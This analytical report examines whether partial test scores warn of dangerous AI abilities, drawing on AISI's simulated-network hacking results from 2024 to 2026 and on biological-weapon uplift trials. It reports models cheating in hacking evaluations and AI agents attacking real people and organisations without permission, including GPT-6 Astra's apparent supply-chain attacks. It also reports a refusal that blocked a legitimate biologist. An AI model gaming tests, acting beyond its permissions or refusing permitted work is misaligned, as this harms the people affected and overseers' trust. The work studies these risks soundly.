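For the leading models of each period, the typical forecasting error (the root mean square, which gives extra weight to large misses) ranged from 8 percentage points for the best method to 20 for the worst. Extrapolating scores directly from release dates gave an error of 12.5 points. An 8-point error matters little when the forecast is 50%, but when the forecast is 3%, the true score could as easily be zero as 11%. Developers most need to know the true score in this low range.

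Pimpale and colleagues then forecast scores for January 2026. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, they predicted 54% for agents with simple tools and 87% for agents that developers had carefully optimised. Two months before that date, Anthropic had reported 81% for Claude Opus 4.5, close to the higher forecast. The gap between the two forecasts is four times the typical error of the best forecasting method. The gap reflects differences in elicitation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, had scored about 33% with the researchers' simple tools and 62% with the best public ones. A forecaster can therefore predict the trend correctly but still badly misjudge how much effort users will put into the model.

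Benchmark scores are also easier to forecast than success on a single dangerous task. A benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks, so its average score rises gradually as models solve more of them, even when success on each task rises steeply. Accurate forecasts of these averages are no evidence that anyone can predict when a model will first complete a particular task.

### Precursor abilities

Developers who use partial scores as a warning rely on precursor abilities, which are easier abilities they expect to appear before a dangerous one. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes three ways this can turn out. Both authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for its pessimism about AI risk.

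A test is meant to detect the precursor early enough for the developer to add safeguards before the dangerous ability appears. For example, a model might learn to complete the first half of an attack a year before it can complete the rest.

The gap may also be shorter than the time between tests. The chance that a test falls inside it is then g / T, where g is the length of the gap and T is the time between tests. With a one-month gap and tests every four months, that chance is 25%. In the other 75% of cases, the developer finds the precursor and the dangerous ability in the same round of tests. More frequent testing makes it more likely that the developer finds the precursor first, but it cannot make the gap longer.

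In the worst case, the precursor ability gives no advance warning, because the dangerous ability appears at the same time or earlier. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that something like a better way of eliciting a model's abilities could produce both at once. They cite a test in which GPT-4 Turbo could exploit 5% of a certain class of software flaws. When other researchers gave the same model better tools, it exploited 71% in single attempts. They also point out that a model may fall just short on every component of a task and score close to zero, even though a slight improvement on each could let it do them all.

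Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests cannot reliably forecast dangerous abilities. They show that all three cases are possible but don't estimate how common each one is. Some precursors are also more reliable warning signs than others. If a task requires a certain step, an agent can't do the whole task before it can do that step, whereas a skill that has only tended to improve alongside the dangerous one may lag behind it. But even the ability to do a necessary step can appear at the last moment, and the agents that skipped milestones show how easily testers can be wrong about which steps are necessary.

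The lack of a precursor matters less for misuse than for a model that acts against its developer's wishes. If a thorough pre-release test finds a dangerous ability that nobody predicted, the developer can still withhold the model from the public, provided nobody steals it. Barnett and Thiergart warn that a misaligned model could do damage during training or internal use, before that test.

### What a test report should publish

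A useful report gives the rate of full completion, the number of attempts and the resulting uncertainty. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack in three of ten attempts. The 95% confidence interval for its success rate is 7% to 65%. AISI later tested a newer version of the model, which succeeded in six of ten attempts, with an interval of 26% to 88%. The intervals overlap so much that these two results alone cannot establish that the newer version was better.

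The report should also give the number of attempts that ended at each step. In its first test, Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average. Three attempts reached step 32, so the other seven must have averaged about 18. If all seven stopped near step 18, a single obstacle may be holding the model back. If their stopping points were spread between steps 5 and 31, the model is more likely to be making scattered mistakes, and someone who keeps trying will get past them.

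When many attempts end at the same step, testers should name that step and start further attempts just after it. A model that finishes easily from there needs only a solution to that step, or a skilled person's help with it, to become usable. Publishing the exact step could help an attacker, so for hacking and biology the developer may have to share it only with governments and trusted evaluators.

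Finally, the number of attempts means little without the computing budget for each one. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model could finish the 32-step attack with fewer than 30 million tokens. A smaller limit cuts off the longest tasks first, so a step that seems to block a model may only be where its budget ran out. AISI now reports how reliable models are and how hard a task they can complete at each of several budgets. If the results are still improving at the largest budget, the reported score is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

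## Hacking tests from 2024 to 2026

Hacking is the best-documented case of a dangerous ability moving from partial to complete success. AISI has had a series of models attack the same simulated company networks, and private firms have run their own tests. Results up to December 2026 can be used to check whether partial scores gave warning of later full successes.

### Single skills

Models learned individual hacking skills well before they could combine them. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks two years earlier. No model could complete an expert-level "capture the flag" challenge before April 2025, but a year later Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at such challenges. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached a similar level the same month, scoring 71.4% on the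 hardest tasks against 68.6% for Mythos Preview, according to Digital Today. The gap between the two models is smaller than the difference between the two figures for Mythos Preview, so it is weak evidence that GPT-5.5 is better.

In mid-2025, these scores showed that models were gaining expert skills, but not when a model would be able to use dozens of them in a row. *CyScenarioBench*, from the security firm Irregular, introduces a test made of whole attack scenarios and reports that models commonly do well on individual tasks but fail to put them in sequence or recover from their own errors. High scores on single tasks overstate what a model with this weakness can accomplish. Irregular concludes that single-task tests underestimate the risk, but that happens later, once models learn to combine steps while their single-task scores, already high, hardly move.

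### The Last Ones

AISI's main test of combined skills is a simulated network called The Last Ones. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from first exploration to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. The network is small and weakly defended, and it contains a route that AISI planted for the model to find. The model starts with access to the network, nobody is watching for intruders, and setting off an alarm has no penalty.

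The table shows the attempts in which models could use up to 100 million tokens. Most of the release dates come from *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study by AISI researchers.

| Model | Released or first reported | Attempts | Full completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 5 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | November 2025 | 5 | 0 |
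| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 10 | 0 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | 5 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 10 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 10 | 3 |
| Newer version of Mythos Preview | May 2026 | 10 | 6 |

(Digital Today's April report gives GPT-5.5 two completions. The table uses the later figure from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.)

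Someone tracking only full successes would have seen six models fail all 40 attempts and then Mythos Preview succeed in three of ten. If Mythos Preview were no better than the earlier models as a group, the chance that all three successes would fall among its ten attempts would be 0.6%. The evidence that it is better than Opus 4.6 alone is weaker. Opus 4.6 had no successes in ten attempts, and if the two models were equally capable, all three successes would go to Mythos Preview about 11% of the time.

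The partial-credit score was more informative. Opus 4.6 completed 16 of the 32 steps on average, and Mythos Preview completed 22. If all steps are equally hard and each attempt ends at the first mistake, an average of 16 implies a success rate of 95.3% per step and 22% on the whole attack. A tester who made this calculation in February would have expected about two completions in Opus 4.6's ten attempts. There would be none 9% of the time, so the model could have been unlucky, or the later steps could be harder than the earlier ones. Either way, the tester should have concluded that the first completion was close. For Mythos Preview, the same calculation gives 97.6% per step and 46% on the whole attack, compared with the three in ten that AISI observed. Halving the error rate per step, from 4.7% to 2.4%, was enough to go from no completions in ten attempts to three.

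The partial score gave warning, but very late. Opus 4.6 came out in February, and AISI published its first results from these simulated networks less than seven weeks before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April.

The score was also easy to misread because it depended on how many tokens a model could use. AISI gave the oldest models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, only 10 million tokens per attempt, while later models got up to 100 million. McFadyen and colleagues tracked five models' scores on The Last Ones as the limit rose to 100 million. Sonnet 4.5 levelled off at a low score and the newer version of Mythos Preview at a high one. The three models in between, GPT-5.1 Codex, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, were still improving when they reached the limit, so a tester could have known that Opus 4.6's average of 16 steps was a lower bound.

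McFadyen and colleagues found the same pattern on 71 separate hacking challenges, where all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. Newer models gained mainly by solving harder challenges and solving them more consistently. They also made better use of large token budgets, so a test with a small fixed budget misses more of a model's ability with each generation. Such a test could show slow progress while well-funded users are gaining the most.

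### A second network and a single obstacle

In April, no model had completed AISI's second simulated network, Cooling Tower, which represents an industrial site. AISI noticed that Mythos Preview had got stuck in the ordinary office systems and never properly reached the industrial ones, so its failure was not evidence that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

By May, a newer version of the same model had completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts. Where the early attempts ended turned out to be more informative than the fact that they failed. Anthropic had not released a new model in the meantime, and AISI points out that its estimates of what AI can do can change with later versions of the same model.

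### Trends that were too slow

AISI also tried to forecast progress with time horizons, the measure that METR uses for software tasks. AISI defines a model's time horizon as the time a human expert would need for hacking tasks that the model completes 80% of the time with 2.5 million tokens. In November 2025 AISI estimated that time horizons doubled every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. An independent forum study, *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*, found a doubling time of about five months using a different set of tasks.

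Revising a doubling time changes a forecast substantially. An ability two doublings away would arrive in 16 months by the November estimate and in just over nine by the February one. Even the faster trend soon underestimated progress. Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes. At one doubling every 4.7 months, its successors would have reached eight hours in August 2027, but by May 2026 Mythos Preview was completing all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt.

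This comparison makes the data look more precise than they are. There were only six tasks, AISI had only a handful of human timings for them, and Sonnet 4.5 may not have been the strongest model of its time. Still, AISI's data showed that progress was speeding up two months before the first full completion, and anyone who then relied on the new trend would clearly have expected more time than there was.

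Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, was more cautious in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It reviewed the public evidence and distinguished finding software flaws that an attacker could use from exploiting them, which means turning them into working attacks. Epoch found a real jump in exploitation, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but could not establish how much Mythos Preview improved flaw-finding in practice.

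The distinction matters because an attacker can benefit from better exploitation alone. Software makers announce many flaws when they release the fixes, and customers often install fixes late, so there is a steady supply of known flaws in systems still in use. Seven months is also long compared with the two months of warning from The Last Ones. A company that planned to have its defences ready seven months before the old trend reached a given level would have had no margin left.

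### Zero Energy

AISI responded by building harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, represents a company that does sensitive commercial research. It took five months to design, build and secure, with help from the security firm SpecterOps and a design review by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. It follows many standard defensive practices, and AISI did not plant a way in, so a model has to find one that AISI did not know about.

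AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reported that the two OpenAI models had solved Zero Energy in every completed run. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) describes the runs in detail.

| Model | Completed runs | Full completions | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | number not given | 0 | – | – |
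| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 | 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, which is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as low as 74%, still far above zero. GPT-5.6 had failed every run. OpenAI published its safety report on GPT-5.6 on 9 July and, according to Alex Goryachev, released Astra eight weeks later, on 4 September.

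The full success rate on Zero Energy no longer distinguishes between models of this quality, but time and cost still do. GPT-6.2 Astra cut both by more than 60% within three months of its predecessor's release. That is a considerable improvement for an attacker who has to pay for every attempt, and a pass/fail score would not show it.

AISI had expected the network to challenge models for longer. Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), an AFP report, says the speed of progress caught the institute off guard, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that AISI had repeatedly revised its forecasts upward during the year. Other tests had given some warning, though. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that Sol had solved 7 of 11 long attack scenarios, all 22 of the firm's medium and hard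 single tasks at least once, and 19 of 197 challenges in its hardest collection, FrontierCyber. Sol had also found and exploited serious, previously unknown flaws in real systems.

After those results, a later model's success was not very surprising. The low score of 19 out of 197, just under 10%, left a lot of room for improvement on the test. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* then reported a sharp increase on FrontierCyber. The older single tasks showed little of the change because Sol had already averaged 94% on attacks in simulated networks and 85% on finding and exploiting flaws, and GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on both.

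The jump from no successful runs to all successful runs may also be partly a result of how the test was run. AISI says Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more time, more tokens or different instructions. GPT-6 Astra needed almost two days for a typical run, so a somewhat slower model could have been making progress when its time ran out.

OpenAI's own ratings rose at the same time. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates Sol "High" for hacking, one level below "Critical". OpenAI defines a model as Critical if, without human help, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model met this definition, and it then gave the model its first Critical rating. In AISI's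 view, the Zero Energy results support that rating for both Astra models.

### How well protected the target was

Irregular's assessment found that GPT-6 Astra could consistently exploit serious flaws across a range of targets but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. This finding and AISI's can both be right, though they seem to conflict, because Zero Energy is hardened only in some ways.

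The test network's security controls are automatic, and no human team watches for intruders and responds. The network is smaller than most company networks and has no cloud systems or real users, so there are fewer ways in but also less to search. A setup mistake gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI intended. They had no passwords, but they began roughly where an attacker would be after getting a foothold. AISI also switched off the safeguards that limit what OpenAI's customers can ask for. Thesis9 also warns about some press coverage that compared the model's fastest run, just over five hours, with the five months that people had spent on the test. Those months went into building the network, and nobody has published how long human attackers would take to break into it.

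The results therefore show that a model can get through a well-built network on its own when nobody is watching. They are weak evidence of whether it could do the same against an alert security team. Irregular measures one relevant skill, evasion, or the ability to avoid detection. Sol scored 51% and GPT-6 Astra 52%, so evasion barely improved in the two months when nearly everything else did.

Evasion may now be the weakest link in an attack on a monitored network, and if it improves, the success rate could rise quickly.

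### Tests that became too easy

A score near 100% is as uninformative as a score near zero. Kasparov's 32 wins in Hamburg could not show how far behind the chess computers were, and when a model solves every challenge, testers can't tell how much harder the challenges could have been before it failed. By 2026, scores near 100% had become a common problem in hacking tests.

David Slater, a co-founder of the security firm Armadin, told Axios that the firm's AI agents had beaten every public hacking benchmark within four weeks, and that by late 2025 the firm considered those tests useless. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports his account and a warning from Stanford's AI Index that models take only months to master tests designed to last for years.

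Scores on ExploitBench, a public benchmark of exploiting software flaws, also reached the maximum, rising from 78.5% for the model before GPT-6 Astra to 100% for GPT-6 Astra. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the same model scored only 39.0% on a version rebuilt from flaws of the previous three months and 42.4% on a harder test called ExploitGym. The gap between 100% and 39% has at least two possible explanations. The recent flaws may be harder to exploit, or the model may have read about the older ones during training. If the second explanation is right, some of the earlier progress on ExploitBench came from memory rather than skill. The rebuilt version and ExploitGym are more useful for tracking later models because scores on them can still rise.

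AISI can still calculate time horizons from its own collection of single tasks only because it limits models to 2.5 million tokens. Without a limit, success rates became too high for the calculation. The limit lets AISI compare new models with old ones, but AISI knows that the resulting time horizons understate what the new ones can do. A reader who uses them to judge how dangerous a model is will therefore underestimate the danger.

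High scores can also overstate a model's ability. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. Some successes may therefore reflect a weakness in the test, although a model that finds an unintended way to succeed is not obviously less dangerous than one that takes the expected route.

### Effects outside the tests

*Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*, an article by the French news site Clubic, reports that more than 100,000 software flaws had been recorded in 2026 by mid-November, more than twice the total for all of 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploited stayed near 1.4%.

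Because the share held steady, the number of exploited flaws must have grown about as fast as the number of recorded ones. 1.4% of 100,000 is 1,400 flaws, compared with fewer than 700 a year earlier if the share was the same then. If AI had only helped researchers record tens of thousands of obscure flaws that no attacker cared about, the share would have fallen by about half.

The figures suggest that attackers are not exploiting a much larger share of known flaws than before, as they might if every criminal could turn any published flaw into an attack. They cannot show whether AI helped with the 1,400. More flaws on record also give attackers more to choose from, and better monitoring can uncover attacks that would previously have gone unnoticed. The count doesn't measure harm either, since one flaw in a widely used product can expose millions of people while another may affect a single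 company. Some flaws from 2026 will first be exploited in 2027, so the share for recent months is likely to rise.

There is more direct evidence that hacking ability carries over from simulations to real software. During OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 Astra found two exploitable flaws that nobody had documented. They were in a web browser and an operating system, according to Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its routine tests had taken sustained action against real people and organisations without permission, and it later examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued such an attack. These cases are too few to establish how often an attack would work against defenders, but they strongly suggest that these models can hack outside a laboratory.

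### Which indicators moved first

The dates below are relative to April 2026, when a model first completed The Last Ones.

| Indicator | Date | Distance from first full completion |
|---|---|---|
| First successes on expert-level single tasks | April 2025 or later | up to 12 months before |
| AISI shortens its doubling time from 8 to 4.7 months | February 2026 | 2 months before |
| A model completes half the steps on average | February 2026 | 2 months before |
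| First full completion | April 2026 | – |
| Full completion in most attempts | May 2026 | 1 month after |
| Release of the first model to solve Zero Energy | September 2026 | 5 months after |
| Recorded flaws pass twice the 2025 total | by mid-November 2026 | about 7 months after |

Partial scores gave warning of full success. The earliest signal, on single tasks, came up to a year ahead but didn't show when full success would come. The average number of completed steps was a much closer measure of full success, and it gave about two months' warning. Zero Energy followed a similar pattern, with two months between Sol's strong results on long scenarios and the release of a model that solved the whole network. Real-world statistics came last and are still too ambiguous to confirm the test results.

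This record covers only one kind of ability in an unusually fast period, and the useful signals are easy to pick out in hindsight. In February 2026, a tester who saw an average of 16 steps could not have known whether the next model would get past the remaining obstacles or whether progress would stall at one of them for a year.

The warning also has to reach people who can use it, and AISI published the Zero Energy results almost three months after GPT-6 Astra went on sale. Defenders have somewhat longer to prepare for models that anyone can download and run without a company's safeguards. In mid-2026, AISI found that the best of these models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. If the gap stayed at four to seven months, downloadable models reached the level of the first Mythos Preview between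 August and November 2026.

The next useful evidence would have to come from tests on networks whose defenders respond to attacks. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) argue that tests now need this realism because models have outgrown simpler settings. They also warn that such tests are far more complex and expensive to build, and that the results depend on the defenders' skill. Zero Energy, which had no defenders, took five months to build, and the first models to complete a run on it solved it every time.

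## Tests of help with biological weapons

In the hacking tests, AISI could count how often a model took over a whole simulated network. Biology has no equivalent test, because nobody can responsibly let people try to make a biological weapon and see who succeeds. Testers therefore have only partial measures, and have to judge how close a model is to being useful to an attacker without ever seeing a full success that would confirm or correct their judgement.

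### A ladder of evidence

Testers rely on four kinds of evidence. Each comes closer to real work than the one before, and each costs more.

| Evidence | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions | Whether the model knows relevant facts | Whether anyone could act on them, or find them online anyway |
| Troubleshooting questions | Whether the model can tell what went wrong in an experiment described in writing | Whether a novice would notice the problem, describe it well and carry out the remedy |
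| Written plans graded by experts | Whether people plan better with the model than without it | Whether the plan would work, and whether its author could carry it out |
| Supervised laboratory work with harmless substitutes | Whether people complete practical tasks more often with the model | Obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and avoiding detection |

Only the laboratory work tests hands-on skill, such as keeping samples clean or judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Biologists call this kind of skill tacit knowledge because people learn it by practice and find it hard to put into words.

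Models have outscored most human experts on written questions for some time. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties, according to METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026). In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) used item response theory, a method related to Elo ratings that accounts for the difficulty of each question. They found that many benchmark questions no longer distinguish between models. Recent progress was concentrated in difficult questions that may matter more for real risk, so a benchmark's average score would understate that progress.

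Models also help novices with written work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices who had AI with novices who had only the internet, on eight sets of questions and computer exercises, some of which took up to 13 hours. AI raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper's figure of "4.16× more accurate" is a ratio of odds, and accuracy itself rose about 3.4-fold.

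### Planning studies in 2024 and 2025

The first studies with participants found little or no uplift. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reports an exercise for the research organisation RAND in which twelve teams wrote plans for a biological attack. Each member could spend up to 80 hours over seven weeks. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had one of two language models. On a nine-point scale of how workable the plans were, teams with one model scored 0.12 points higher than the internet-only teams, and teams with the other scored 0.56 points lower. Chance could easily explain both differences.

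The study divided only twelve teams among three conditions, and one unusually able member can change a team's score. The experts also judged none of the plans workable, so it is hard to tell from the scores how far the teams were from succeeding.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger study of 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 people at student level. Half of each group could use GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half only the internet. Everyone worked alone on five research tasks, and graders scored each answer out of ten without knowing which group it came from. GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points for the experts and 0.25 for the students. The comparison between experts and students is unreliable because the experts' version of GPT-4 answered dangerous questions, while the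 students had the public version and spent time trying to get around its refusals.

Neither increase was statistically significant by OpenAI's standard. A researcher who tests many differences will find some by luck, so OpenAI used a correction that divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. With 25 comparisons, for example, chance must produce a result no more than 0.2% of the time for it to count as significant. OpenAI acknowledges that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had been the only comparison. Walsh (2024) reports that critics objected to the correction. Their objection was reasonable, because a strict standard protects against false alarms, but in a safety test, as OpenAI itself says, missing a danger can do far more harm.

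Walsh's own criticism applies to both studies. They measured whether people could find and organise information, so even "mild uplift" in creating a threat may overstate what they found. OpenAI noted that bioterrorism is rare even though much dangerous information is already easy to find online. It concluded that the obstacle is more likely to be something other than information, such as expertise or access to a laboratory.

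Anthropic ran a planning trial in 2025 before it released Claude Opus 4. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, according to Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025). One group used basic internet resources, and another also used Claude without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan said that Opus 4 performed at a "significantly greater" level than Google search and earlier models, according to *New Claude Model Triggers Safeguards at Anthropic*.

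A trial with about nine people per group has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if that difference is at least roughly 1.4 times the typical spread of scores within a group. A significant result from such a small trial therefore suggests a large effect, though small trials tend to exaggerate the effects they detect. A higher rubric score does not show that more of the plans would have worked. Few developers had gathered even this much evidence. The Future of Life Institute reviewed seven companies in July 2025 and listed a trial with human participants only for Anthropic. OpenAI's study of GPT-4 was well over a year old by then.

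### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in a real laboratory. From June to August 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience could attend 39 four-hour sessions. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Participants received training only in safety and how to use a language model.

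The participants tried five tasks that stand in for the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using only harmless materials. The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. (Some of the counts below follow from the differences and ratios that Hong and colleagues published.)

| Task | Internet only (76 people) | Internet and AI (77 people) |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5 (6.6%) | 4 (5.2%) |
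| Core: growing cells | 42 (55%) | 53 (69%) |
| Core: assembling DNA | 14 (18%) | 12 (16%) |
| Core: producing a harmless virus | 9 (12%) | 14 (18%) |
| Measuring small volumes | 59 (78%) | 63 (82%) |
| Measuring RNA | 5 (7%) | 8 (10%) |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The gap in growing cells comes closest, since chance alone would produce one at least this large in favour of AI about 6% of the time. People with AI also succeeded at that task about six days sooner on average. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6.

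The trial was much less sensitive than its designers had intended. They had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, and outside forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. Because only five people in the internet group completed them, the AI group would have needed 13 completions, 2.6 times the internet group's rate, for the difference to be statistically significant.

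If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, raising the completion rate from 6.6% to 12.4%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. If AI had tripled the odds, the chance would have been 73%. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the groups' completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI making completion about a quarter as likely or more than twice as likely. The result counts strongly against a fivefold increase, which would have meant about 25 completions instead of the four observed.

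AI appeared to help more when partial progress was measured. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a larger share of people reach the step in 21 cases. These leads are not 21 separate pieces of evidence, because the steps are not independent. Anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has usually passed the first four, so if a few more people in one group happen to start well, that group can lead at every later step. Under a statistical model that allows for this, the chance that AI really helped people get further was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

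In the trial's virus task, 10 people in the AI group reached the official milestone, but 14 met the final criterion. The two criteria measured different things, so participants could meet the final one without reaching the milestone.

### Whether laboratory work is the bottleneck

This evidence could mean that written tests exaggerate the danger. AI more than tripled novices' accuracy on written and computer tasks, but in the laboratory the AI group completed the core tasks slightly less often than the group without AI. Both laboratory groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because it is easier to learn a manual skill by watching. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI came to think it helped them less, while people without it came to think it would have helped them more.

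Real attackers would also face obstacles that the trial removed. Hong and colleagues supplied an equipped laboratory and the materials, and participants never had to join the tasks into one continuous project. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would only double, which implies that laboratory skill is one of several obstacles.

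Participants in the trial failed because they chose the wrong materials or method, as well as because they lacked manual skill. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and a colleague (2026) re-examined the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for the DNA task. Before starting the practical work, participants had to choose the right materials, which they could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly because their requests included the right items. The notebooks showed that only 33 went on to use the right ones, and four of those used the wrong method.

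That left 29 people who could have succeeded in the laboratory, and 12 of them did. Their success rate was 41%, about twice the 21% that the original count implied. If the other 31 people who requested materials had received good advice and succeeded at the same rate, the AI group would have had about 25 successes, or 32%, compared with 18% for the internet group. This estimate is probably too high, since people who chose well may also have been better at the practical work. Even so, it shows how an error in a partial score can make the wrong step look like the bottleneck.

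*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that biosecurity experts rely too much on attackers' inexperience, because misuse may require only basic laboratory skills. The trial gives this argument some support. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be hard to learn without a teacher, but more than half of the internet group succeeded.

The second reading is that a null result for one generation of models is weak evidence about the next. Rodriguez and colleagues report that the models of 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back, and that they handle badly worded questions better. Better advice may still not lead more people to finish, and only another trial with participants can show whether it does. Such trials are slow. Hong and colleagues published their results six months after the last session, and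 by then Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6.

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, conclude that models can already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons. The laboratory trial provides little evidence that this is true for novices, but it did not test trained people. The forum post *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* argues that AI help for experts matters more than help for novices and comes sooner. Experts already have the practical skill that novices lack, though there are far fewer of them and they can do much of the work without AI.

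### Safeguards without proof

Developers have acted while the two sides still disagree. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it switched on a stronger set of protections called AI Safety Level 3, which make it harder to steal the model or get its help with biological and similar weapons. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, quote Anthropic's description of this as a "precautionary and provisional action". Anthropic acted because it could no longer confidently rule out that Opus 4 would give dangerous help to people with a basic scientific education, though it had not established that the model would do so.

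That reverses the burden of proof. In a conventional trial, the default assumption is that the model makes no difference, and rejecting it takes strong evidence, so a small or unlucky trial tends to favour release. If the developer instead has to rule out a dangerous level of uplift, a small trial favours caution. Under that standard, the laboratory trial would not have justified removing the safeguards, because its confidence interval includes a doubling of the completion rate and it did not test experts at all.

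Anthropic could act at once because, as its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains, it had begun work on the protections while its best model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not yet need them. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* takes a similar position and rejects waiting for a biological attack or accident before deciding how much protection is enough.

By 2026, developers were also deciding who could use their models for biology. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind-5.5* (2026) says that the company's life sciences model was available worldwide from September, but only to organisations that qualify for its trusted-access programme. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* sets out a plan that combines such access for defenders with earlier detection of outbreaks and faster development of treatments. These measures would help whether or not an attacker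 had used AI.

In the same month, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons development*, 2026). There were five cases, according to Gounder's *Anthropic report* (2026). They fit the argument that tests should focus more on trained users. But five cases cannot show how common such use is, and monitoring may detect scientists more easily because their questions are more specific.

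Precaution has drawbacks, including for legitimate researchers. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) describes an informal comparison in which a molecular biologist asked six models about a method for preparing patient samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The older Opus 5 answered, as did four models that anyone can download, and the biologist rated two of those four above Opus 5. One question and one judge are not enough to rank the models, but the comparison shows that a refusal by one company's model may inconvenience an honest researcher while a determined attacker can use another model.

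## How to set a warning threshold

Anthropic could switch on stronger safeguards for biology without waiting for proof because it had already built them. Safeguards that do not yet exist can take months or years to prepare, so a developer has to start work on them while its models still fail the dangerous task. The level of ability at which it starts is the warning threshold. This is lower than the capability threshold, the level at which the developer or a regulator requires the safeguards to be in place. The distance between the two thresholds is the safety margin. The safeguards come late if the margin is too small, but too large a margin means the developer spends money and restricts honest users because of a danger that may be years away.

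### From acceptable risk to a level of ability

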